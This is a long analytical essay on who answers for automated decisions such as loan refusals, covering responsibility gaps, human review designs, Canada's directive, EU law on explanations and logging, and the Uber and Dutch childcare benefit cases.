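Sometimes it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it would do. If the machine keeps changing its behaviour in use, neither may be able to. People still want someone to answer for the outcome, and the reviewer is the nearest person to ask, so a moral crumple zone is likely to form where there is a responsibility gap.

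A good example of such a gap would be a credit model that retrains itself every night and starts rejecting good applicants for a reason neither the software company nor the bank could have foreseen. The courier's refusal and the Tempe crash are not good examples, because the refusal came from a merged file and Uber could have anticipated that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied in 2018 that people can control a system without predicting everything it does. They set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands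 what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The bank's reason for refusing people is that they don't repay their debts. The model refused the courier because of a stranger's debts, and would have refused her however reliably she had paid her own, so in her case it failed the tracking condition. The tracing condition would be met if, for example, the head of lending knew that the model never compares addresses and accepted that she was responsible for using it anyway. The officer who clicked "confirm" probably understood the model least of everyone involved, so the tracing condition gives no reason to blame him in particular.

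This closes the gap only for systems that meet the conditions. If nobody at the bank understands the model that retrains itself, tracing fails, and Matthias's problem remains for each of its decisions. But somebody approved its use, and it seems reasonable to hold that person responsible for approving a model that nobody understood, even if they could not have foreseen a particular refusal.

Another objection to Matthias is that an organisation can be answerable even when no individual is to blame. In 2007 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. A bank meets these conditions because it chose the model, has a risk department to assess it, and can switch it off.

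Corrêa and colleagues give a reason for still wanting an individual to be liable. Liability is supposed to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and they call the abilities to make amends and to be deterred "inherently human, so far". In their example, a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis becomes accountable for it. This explains why software can't be liable, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should be, because companies also pay compensation and change their behaviour to avoid fines. The courier's officer might not have 3,000 euros to give her, and he can't change the target of 300 files, however much he fears being held liable.

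If nobody behaved badly, it would be unjust to punish an employee so that the victim has someone to be angry with. This is true even though a company can't feel guilt and some people will find a corporate apology unsatisfying.

### Three designs for a loan decision

How responsible the reviewer is for an outcome also depends on what the software lets him do. Chiodo and colleagues try to define this precisely using the *oracle machine*, an idea from the theory of computation. It is a program that can stop, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In their model the oracle is a human, who may be tired, biased or wrong. They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, so merely being able to halt the program doesn't count.

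They then distinguish three designs by the number of real queries.

| Design | Real queries | In computability theory | A loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The program computes a total function, with a result for every input that doesn't depend on the human | The model refuses the courier, and the officer can only release the letter or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the result | A many-one reduction | The model reports a high risk of default, and the officer chooses between refusal, the full loan and a smaller one |
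| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | A Turing reduction | The software asks whether both addresses are the courier's. The officer phones her and answers no, so it removes the missed payments, recalculates and asks about her income |

A system can be designed as one kind and work as another in use. If the officer refuses everyone whose risk is above a set figure, a line of code could replace him, so what was designed as an endpoint action has become trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues read the SCHUFA case this way, with the banks in the officer's role.

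They prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the software is doing. If the software asks whether two addresses belong to one person, the officer learns that it has been treating them as if they did. With an endpoint action, he sees a risk figure and may not know where it came from. But they claim that exchanging more questions and answers, while making the decision more explainable, unavoidably makes it harder to say whether the human or the machine caused a bad result, because every answer affects the next question and every question affects how the human thinks about the case.

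An arithmetic example, close to one in the paper, shows the difficulty of assigning blame. Suppose a program needs to know whether the sum of two unknown whole numbers is odd or even. It asks a person whether the first number is even, and then whether the second is. The program needs both answers, though the second may look decisive because both results are still possible after the first. If the result is wrong, the list of answers doesn't show which one was mistaken.

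The bank could still check the two numbers and find out whether both addresses were the courier's, which weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. If the officer answered yes without phoning her, his mistake is easier to find than if he had only made a single click. The claim is more convincing when the questions call for judgement, such as whether her income is stable enough, because then there may be no correct answer to compare with his. Chiodo and colleagues define the three designs formally but argue for the trade-off in prose, without proving it.

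They also say that responsibility is relatively clear in the two simpler designs. But knowing who clicked doesn't establish whether the reviewer had the time and information to click differently, and treating the two questions as the same creates a moral crumple zone.

Where nobody can separate the causes, they suggest borrowing from English law on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos could not prove whose fibres had made them ill, so the courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk. A court could similarly hold a bank liable for overworking its officers, without proof that a less tired officer would have spotted the mismatch. Dividing the loss would be harder than with asbestos, because a judge can count the years a worker spent in each factory, but nobody knows what share of the risk comes from a target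 of 300 files.

### Does exposure make reviewers careful?

There is a practical case for making reviewers personally answerable even if they don't deserve all the blame, because an officer who expects to be penalized for a bad refusal has a reason to read the file.

Some experiments have found that accountability can reduce automation bias. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of people doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had not reported and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

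Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found no significant effect of accountability on professional pilots in a simulator. The pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison is weaker evidence, since careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. External pressure may also add little for professionals who already take the job seriously. Participants in both studies faced no threat of damages or prosecution, so neither study shows what personal liability would do.

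The kind of pressure on a reviewer seems to matter a great deal. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also has to be well informed and care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

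Penalties can also push reviewers in the wrong direction. Let *q* be the probability, in the officer's view, that the model is wrong about a case. Suppose he pays a penalty *a* for agreeing with a wrong output and *b* for overriding a right one. His expected penalty is *qa* if he agrees and (1 − *q*)*b* if he overrides, so he does better to override when

*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If the penalties for wrongly agreeing with the model and wrongly overriding it are equal, the reviewer overrides whenever he thinks the model is more likely wrong than right. If agreeing with a mistake costs him 100 euros because everybody else did the same, but a mistaken override costs him 1,000, he agrees defensively, overriding only when he is at least 91 percent sure that the model is wrong. If the penalties are reversed, he overrides whenever he sees more than a 9 percent chance of an error, and so overturns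 many correct decisions.

Doubling both penalties gives him more reason to study the file but leaves these thresholds where they were. An organisation that wants careful reviewers should therefore look at how the two penalties compare before it makes either of them larger. (An officer with 96 seconds can't respond to a larger penalty by reading more anyway, which leaves him only the safer button.)

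Reviewers may well face unequal penalties for accepting and rejecting a system's advice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When the system had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. A doctor who worries about juries so has a reason to agree with the system, at least when it recommends the standard treatment. The experiment measured what potential jurors think, and doctors may not respond to that incentive.

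### What the officer should answer for

The useful part of accountability pressure is having to justify how one decided, and the officer can do that without being liable for the result. It is reasonable to ask him which parts of the courier's file he opened, whether he noticed the two addresses, and why he typed the reason he did, because nobody else can answer these questions. He can't explain why the credit agency merged two files, why the model didn't compare addresses, or why he had 300 cases that day, and the bank should not be able to hold him liable for any of it.

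This protection has limits. If the reviewer had plenty of time, saw that the addresses didn't match and confirmed the refusal because he wanted to go home, the bank could fairly discipline him for his own conduct, but it would still owe the courier an explanation and compensation. Similarly, Vasquez had to answer for the phone and Uber for the empty passenger seat and the videos that hardly anyone watched, and blaming one of them more doesn't require blaming the other less.

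Separating the two duties may also produce better explanations. An officer who could lose his savings by admitting that he never looked at the addresses has a reason to say he can't remember. American law partly separates the two duties in accident investigations by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages arising from the accident. That rule covers only civil claims, so it would not reassure an operator who fears prosecution.

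## How intervention and answerability are joined

The credit officer can tell an ombudsman which parts of the courier's file he opened only if he remembers, and he probably won't remember after a few thousand more refusals. A bank that wants to be able to explain its decisions later has to arrange for that when it decides who reviews what. European law mostly deals with review and explanation in separate provisions. Canada's federal government covers both in one rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments.

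### Canada's four levels

Before a department uses a system, it has to fill in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score determines how much people must be involved in each decision and what the department must explain to the people affected. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk may take 15 percent off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

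Suppose a benefits system scores 96 points for risk, or 57 percent. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 points for its precautions, the score drops to about 82 points, or 48 percent. That moves the system to Level II, where software may decide alone. The department can earn some of those 62 points by consulting people and protecting their privacy, which is worthwhile but doesn't make a refusal more likely to be correct.

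The scoring has other weaknesses. The questions about impact on people are worth only 52 points, or 31 percent of the total, so a system that gets the worst possible answer on every one is still rated only Level II if it scores nothing elsewhere. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is correct, so on questions about risk, an unknown risk is scored as if it were low.

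The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the draft of that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted text numbers its clauses differently, so some of the wording may also have changed.

| Level and score | Human involvement | Explanation | Recourse | Who approves the system |
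|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, up to 25% | Software may decide. Staff check its quality and can override it | A public, plain-language account of how the system works | The department tells people how to challenge the decision, and the route must be timely, effective and easy to use | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme |
| II, 26–50% | As at Level I | Also individual reasons for every refusal or regulatory action, including the main factors and how officers used the output | As at Level I | The assistant deputy minister |
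| III, 51–75% | A human reviews the output for accuracy and appropriateness and makes the final decision | As at Level II | As at Level I | The deputy head of the department |
| IV, 76–100% | As at Level III | As at Level II | As at Level I | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reserved the final decision for a human at Levels III and IV, but it didn't require anyone to approve systems at Levels I and II. The draft requires a senior official to approve those as well. The same official, usually the assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment, the human involvement, the explanations and the recourse, so one person answers for both how the system is overseen and how refusals are explained.

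The directive also deals with the supplier's trade secrets, which could stop a head of lending from explaining a bought-in model. A department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outsiders test it. It has to secure that right in the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

These rules still apply to a system when an official is added to the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules cover software that only assists an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that they may also extend to AI agents, because they cover any system that assists or replaces human judgement.

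Much still depends on how honestly a department fills in the questionnaire. Canada's immigration department put its system for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the published assessment, in which the department rated the overall impact as moderate but the impact on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. The department reasoned, in part, that the software only sorts applications and automates only favourable findings. No applicant gets an automatic refusal, but an officer who receives an application that the software did not pass may suspect something is wrong with it.

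### What a decision record must contain

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, argue that public authorities should give detailed reasons for automated decisions, especially about the information and data used. They regard such reasons as a precondition for any human review and a basis for effective remedies and regular monitoring. The reviewer and the ombudsman therefore need much of the same material, although the ombudsman also needs to know what the reviewer did with it.

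The record for the courier's refusal needs the entries in the table below. The last column compares them with the logs that the EU's AI Act will require for a high-risk credit model.

| Entry in the record | What a forum can find out from it | Does the AI Act expressly require it in the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and its thresholds | Whether the bank had tested the version that refused her | No |
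| Inputs and where they came from | That the missed payments belonged to another address | No |
| Output and confidence | What the model recommended before anyone looked | No, though monitoring is hardly possible without it |
| The trigger that fired, if any | Why the case reached an officer, or why it didn't | No |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether both addresses were on his screen | No |
| Time spent | Whether he could have compared them | No |
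| Action and reason | Whether he agreed with the model, and on what grounds | No |

Article 12 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during its use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match. The provider of a credit model has to work out which events to log to meet the article's general purposes. A good provider would surely log the model's output and probably its version.

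The larger gap is in the records of the human's review. Article 12 covers events in the AI system, but the officer may do his review in the bank's own case-handling software. Even the biometric list, which identifies the verifiers, doesn't include what they saw or how long they looked. Levitina criticises the GDPR and the AI Act more generally for falling short on the quality of human oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

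Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep their logs with the documents that financial services law requires, so they may keep them longer. But an employer that screens applicants could delete its logs after six months, when a rejected applicant may have only just learned that software was involved. By comparison, a British bank customer generally has six years to take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. These logging duties are among those postponed until December 2027.

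The bank also needs to store a copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it. If the record only links to the customer database, and the bank corrects the courier's file after she complains, the ombudsman will open the link and find two matching addresses.

A full record also has drawbacks. It contains a lot of personal data about applicants, and the time spent on each file is data about the officer, who may reasonably object to his employer timing him. That time is also easy to falsify, since he can leave a file open without reading it. The EDPS recommends in its checklist that every organisation document its oversight, with more formal arrangements where the risk is high. That would justify keeping a record of what the officer saw on screen for a refused loan, but not for a declined newsletter offer.

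### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the courier to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, though she can't demand the whole record. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this entitlement amounted to a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of that debate on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, would not explain how it reached that result. An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the Court of Justice.

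The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. Rödl & Partner's *France*, a law firm's note on automated decisions, describes the ruling as a balance between the person's right to information and the protection of confidential calculation methods. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access.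 Under this ruling, SCHUFA could no longer refuse OQ's request simply by calling its weights secret, although she might still not get to see them.

From an explanation of the kind the Court suggested, the courier might learn that the model would have approved her loan without the four missed payments. This is useful, but she would still have to discover that the payments weren't hers. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* goes further. In its loan example, the applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. With the dates of the missed payments and the name of the lender, the courier would see the mistake immediately.

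The judgment itself may matter less in the UK, a point *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes in discussing the British reforms. The Court's judgments since the UK left the EU do not bind British courts in any case.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes *on the basis of* a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The courier would have this right even if an officer had studied her file for an hour. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and EU or national law can restrict it. Like the duty to report serious incidents, it will have little practical effect until the postponed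 rules apply.

### Why an appeal belongs to both safeguards

An appeal makes a second person look at the case, and it makes the bank state, sometimes for the first time, why it decided as it did. A bank can easily provide one without the other. If a senior officer quietly approves the loan on appeal, the courier gets her van but never learns about the merged file, and the next lender refuses her again. If a complaints clerk gives a careful explanation but has no power to change anything, she has an account without any intervention. (The courier's own complaints department managed neither.)

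A good appeal therefore needs a reviewer who did not make the first decision, who can change it, and who sees the original record and whatever the applicant adds. The reviewer should form a view of the evidence before reading the first officer's reasons, to avoid simply agreeing with a colleague. The bank then has to give written reasons, which limit what it can say later. If it told the courier in March that her repayment history was the problem, it can't easily tell the ombudsman in June that the problem was her income.

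Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, also gives human review two roles. Review before the decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. Data protection law can also require the organisation to give the person a review. The bank can't use the officer's original review to satisfy a later request for human intervention, because the courier had no chance to tell him anything.

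### Learning from overturned decisions

Overturned decisions are also evidence about the triggers. The draft Canadian amendment would require departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. It includes no method for doing so, and the obvious one, reducing automatic refusals whenever appeals succeed, can go wrong.

Suppose the lender issues 1,000 automatic refusals in a month, each with a confidence between 0.93 and 0.95. If the model is well calibrated, 50 to 70 of them should be wrong. A hundred applicants appeal, and the lender overturns 40 refusals. The error rate for all 1,000 refusals is probably between 4 and 40 percent. It would be 4 percent only if all 900 people who didn't appeal were rightly refused, and it is probably below 40 percent because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

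The lender needs to look at some of those 900. If *N* is the number of refusals, *A* the number of appeals, *V* the number overturned and *s* the share of errors in a random sample of the rest, the error rate is approximately

(*V* + *s*(*N* − *A*)) / *N*.

Suppose the lender reads 60 of the files that nobody appealed and finds that 6 of the decisions, or 10 percent, were wrong. The formula gives an overall error rate of (40 + 0.10 × 900) / 1,000, or 13 percent. At the lender's costs, review pays once the error rate exceeds 7 percent, so the lender should raise its confidence threshold for refusals to at least 0.95. A sample of 60 is small, and the true share of wrong decisions among the unappealed files could be from about 4 to 20 percent. But even 4 percent would make the overall error rate 7.6 percent, which is still above 7 percent.

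Before changing the threshold, the lender should find out why it overturned the 40 refusals. If 28 of them involved merged files, a check for conflicting addresses would catch most such refusals with far less work than reading every file in that range. If applicants won because they sent a payslip that the lender hadn't asked for, the model and the threshold may be fine, and the lender should ask for payslips at the start.

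A lender that adjusts its thresholds using only appeals will also never correct for loans it wrongly approved, because nobody appeals an approval. The number of appeals can double because the refusal letter starts explaining how to appeal, so a manager who has to keep that number low may be tempted to make the letter less clear.

### How a careful reviewer can remove rights

The two safeguards can also work against each other. Suppose the officer had spent twelve minutes carefully reviewing the courier's file and still missed the second address. The refusal would then have had meaningful human involvement, so Article 22 would not give the courier the right to demand human intervention, put her side or contest the result. A non-customer with the same muddled file, refused by software alone, could do all three. It is also doubtful whether the courier could demand information about the logic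 behind the decision, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this "at least" for solely automated decisions and does not say whether it covers others.

An officer who properly reviews 30 files a day and errs in 5 percent of them would make about 30 wrong decisions a month, and the people affected would have fewer rights than those whose files he never looked at.

The organisation also makes the initial judgement about whether people are meaningfully involved in its decisions. According to the ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, most employers it examined believed that they were, and that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. An employer with that belief doesn't tell rejected applicants that they can ask for human intervention, so they don't ask. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the UK's 2025 Act is ambiguous and encourages token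 involvement. The Act lets the government define meaningful involvement more closely by regulation, which could reduce the ambiguity but wouldn't remove the incentive for token involvement.

One reply is that the courier loses less than it seems. Whoever decides, the GDPR lets her see her data, learn where the bank got them if it knows, and have mistakes corrected. She could find the missed payments that way. But she would have to suspect an error first, and correcting the file doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider the loan.

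A more principled reply is that people have always had to accept loan officers' decisions without a statutory right to an explanation, so a decision that a person really makes needs no extra rights. This is convincing if the officer reached his own view, but much less so if he relied partly on a score he can't explain, because the applicant is then worse off than one in 1985, who could at least ask the man who had decided.

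The better solution is to attach the rights to the use of the system, as Article 86 and the Canadian directive do, and as the Consumer Credit Directive does for consumer loans. Applicants then keep their rights even when a person reviews the decision carefully. But far more decisions then carry a duty to explain, including many in which software played a minor part. Canada limits this burden by requiring individual reasons only for refusals and regulatory actions at Level II or above.

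### When a recorded approval protects the organisation

A record can also help the bank avoid giving a proper account. "An experienced officer reviewed and approved this decision" sounds like an answer, and a busy forum may accept it, much as Green fears.

The obvious remedy is to record more than the approval. A record with only a name, a time and the word "confirmed" protects the bank. If the record also shows that the review took 96 seconds, that the screen displayed two different addresses, and that the typed reason was the same as in the previous 40 cases, it is evidence against the bank's process. Forums should ask for those entries and draw conclusions when a bank hasn't kept them, because otherwise the bank does best by recording as little as possible.

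Fuller records alone won't fix this. If officers know that an ombudsman may read their reasons, some will write better reasons, while others will paste in text that only sounds better. A forum can tell the difference only by comparing many records, which an ombudsman handling a single complaint rarely does.

### Green's proposal

Green would start earlier, before the agency buys the system. He proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms.

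An agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify doing so in writing. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

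At present, an agency can usually assume that its reviewers will catch errors until somebody shows that they don't. Green's rule would require the agency to test them first, for instance with planted errors. He doesn't want to ban algorithms or let them run without people.

Canada already does part of this. Systems at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the department must publish the review or a summary before using the system. But the reviewer can be a government expert or a contractor, and the public can read the result but not approve it. Only Level IV systems need approval from elected politicians, through the Treasury Board.

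The first objection is cost. Suppose officers make mistakes in 8 percent of files without a model and in 5 percent with it. A test with a good chance of detecting that difference needs about 1,050 files in each condition. At 40 euros a review, this comes to 84,000 euros, and the lender's ten reviewers could finish in just over a week. By the lender's earlier figures, unreviewed mistakes cost it over four times as much every day, so the test is cheap by comparison. A small town with one welfare officer would need her full-time for more than ten weeks. Towns that buy the same software could share a test, although its results may not carry over to an office with a heavier workload. The test also needs files whose right answers are known, and those answers are hard to establish for people an agency turned down.

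Delay is a more serious objection. If a new system would prevent ten wrongful refusals every working day, six months of public review would leave about 1,250 people wrongly refused. But if the system would cause ten more a day, the same delay would spare as many people, and nobody can know which it is without the evidence that Green asks for. As a compromise, an agency could use the system on a random share of cases for a limited time, with close review, and compare the results. This would relax Green's rule, since some people would be subject to the system before the public had approved it. It would also be quicker than full approval, which might be out of date by the time it arrived if the supplier updates the software every few months.

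Democratic approval may not protect the people most at risk either. Voters who dislike benefit claimants might approve a harsh fraud detector, so courts would still have to enforce claimants' rights. A private lender has no electorate, so the nearest equivalent to democratic approval would be a regulator's approval.

### One table for the lender

The lender can't wait for such a law, but it can write down both safeguards together. The table below does this, using illustrative deadlines. The one-month deadline for an appeal matches the usual GDPR limit for answering a request. If a reviewer is late, the lender holds the letter, so a missed deadline never counts as consent.

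The head of lending answers for every refusal, including those that nobody reviewed, because she approved the thresholds for human review. Once a year she certifies that the lender has tested those thresholds, an idea borrowed from the US trading rule 15c3-5. The chief risk officer answers for stopping the model, because the head of lending has sales targets and might restart it too soon.

The lender needs enough reviewers for the cases in the first column. Each day it has 1,200 uncertain cases, 88 sampled ones and perhaps 60 with conflicting data. At twelve minutes each, these require 34 reviewers, not counting any needed for appeals.

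| Trigger | Reviewer | Time limit | Record | Answerable person | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.93 | Credit officer who can change the outcome | End of the next working day | All seven entries | Head of lending | Ombudsman |
| Conflicting name, address or date of birth | Officer trained in identity errors, who contacts the applicant | Five working days | All seven entries, and what the applicant said | Head of lending | Ombudsman or data protection regulator |
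| Random 1 percent of the other cases | Officer who decides before seeing the output | Ten working days | The officer's own decision, then the model's | Head of lending | The lender's board |
| None | Nobody | None | Version, inputs, output, and the fact that no trigger fired | Head of lending | Ombudsman or data protection regulator |
| Appeal | Senior officer who took no part in the first decision | One month | The first record, new evidence, the result and the cause of any error | Head of lending | Ombudsman, then a court |
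| 28 errors in the random sample within ten working days | Duty manager who can stop the model | One hour | The count, who stopped the model, who restarted it and why | Chief risk officer | Financial regulator |

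## Four failures followed from decision to account

A plan like the lender's table can fail in any of its columns. Uber drivers, Dutch parents, Australian benefit recipients and American nursing-home patients all faced decisions that involved software, and all had trouble getting anyone to explain those decisions.

### Uber's drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track its drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and to deactivate their accounts. Drivers without an account get no trips, so they immediately lose that income. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the grounds for temporary suspension included taking needless detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

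According to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), software alone imposed these suspensions. The AP also found that software deactivated drivers with low ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked with the AP on the case. Its summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

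Uber used human reviewers before it permanently deactivated a driver for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of a later court case by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, a program called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the program's output. The two also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers*. On paper, this is a strong category trigger, quite close to the two-person check that the AI Act requires for biometric identification.

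Four drivers who had lost their accounts in this way sued in Amsterdam. The district court accepted in March 2021 that the reviewers' involvement was real, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no example of team members talking to a blocked driver and basing their decision on the conversation. Uber had therefore failed to show that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before deactivating the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

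The judgment establishes only that Uber could not show that the reviewers in Kraków had read the other three cases rather than just clicking through them. Under the GDPR, the company has to be able to show that it complied. A decision record of what the two employees had opened and discussed might have won the case for Uber.

Uber had plenty of notice that drivers objected. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In a separate case in April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to restore several British drivers' accounts within a week, though Uber had not appeared to defend itself (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber says it stopped the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022 (Nairametrics,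 *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026).

Even after the drivers had won, they had to go back to court for the explanation. The Court of Appeal had ordered Uber to tell them which factors counted in the decision and how heavily. Uber sent more information about its human reviewers but nothing meaningful about the software, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Uber argued that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. In October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed two of the drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, rising by 4,000 euros a day. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding the information to avoid revealing how its business worked.

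The French complaint had moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. Before ruling on the automated decisions, the AP fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros for the automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 and a little under half the legal maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

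Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, notes that no court has given a final ruling. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Its defence of the temporary suspensions is weaker, because it says only that they were usually brief and that a human reviewed the case before any suspension for fraud became permanent. Even a brief suspension may matter to a driver who lives on the week's fares.

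The company also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few people were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. But the AP has not published its own count, so it is hard to judge how widespread the harm was.

The fine goes to the state, not to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. By then, a driver the software blocked in 2018 had waited eight years.

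### Dutch parents

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they contained errors. The office sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for manual review and did not let the model refuse any itself. The score was therefore a case trigger, a safeguard that Uber's suspended drivers lacked. But one factor in the score was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to Amnesty International research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021).

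The officials received the high score the model gave a family without any reasons for it, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's main report on the scandal. An official in that position can't check whether the suspicion is sound. She can only search the file for something wrong, and because she knows the file was flagged as risky, she may well read a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

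A biased trigger does harm even if officials treat every file alike. In an invented example, 10,000 citizens and 10,000 non-citizens apply, 2 percent of each group have made a serious error, and officials wrongly accuse 5 percent of the honest applicants they examine. If the model sends 500 citizens and 3,000 non-citizens to review, officials find 10 real errors among the citizens and 60 among the non-citizens. They also wrongly accuse about 25 citizens and 147 non-citizens.

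Anyone who looked only at the number of errors found would wrongly conclude that non-citizens made six times as many as citizens. Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022) mentions that the tax office's model was self-learning, so it could have learned the same false pattern if its developers treated every unexamined file as correct.

A fraud accusation could ruin a family. The tax office read the law strictly, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be more than ten thousand euros. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers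 of fraud. Most had low incomes, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

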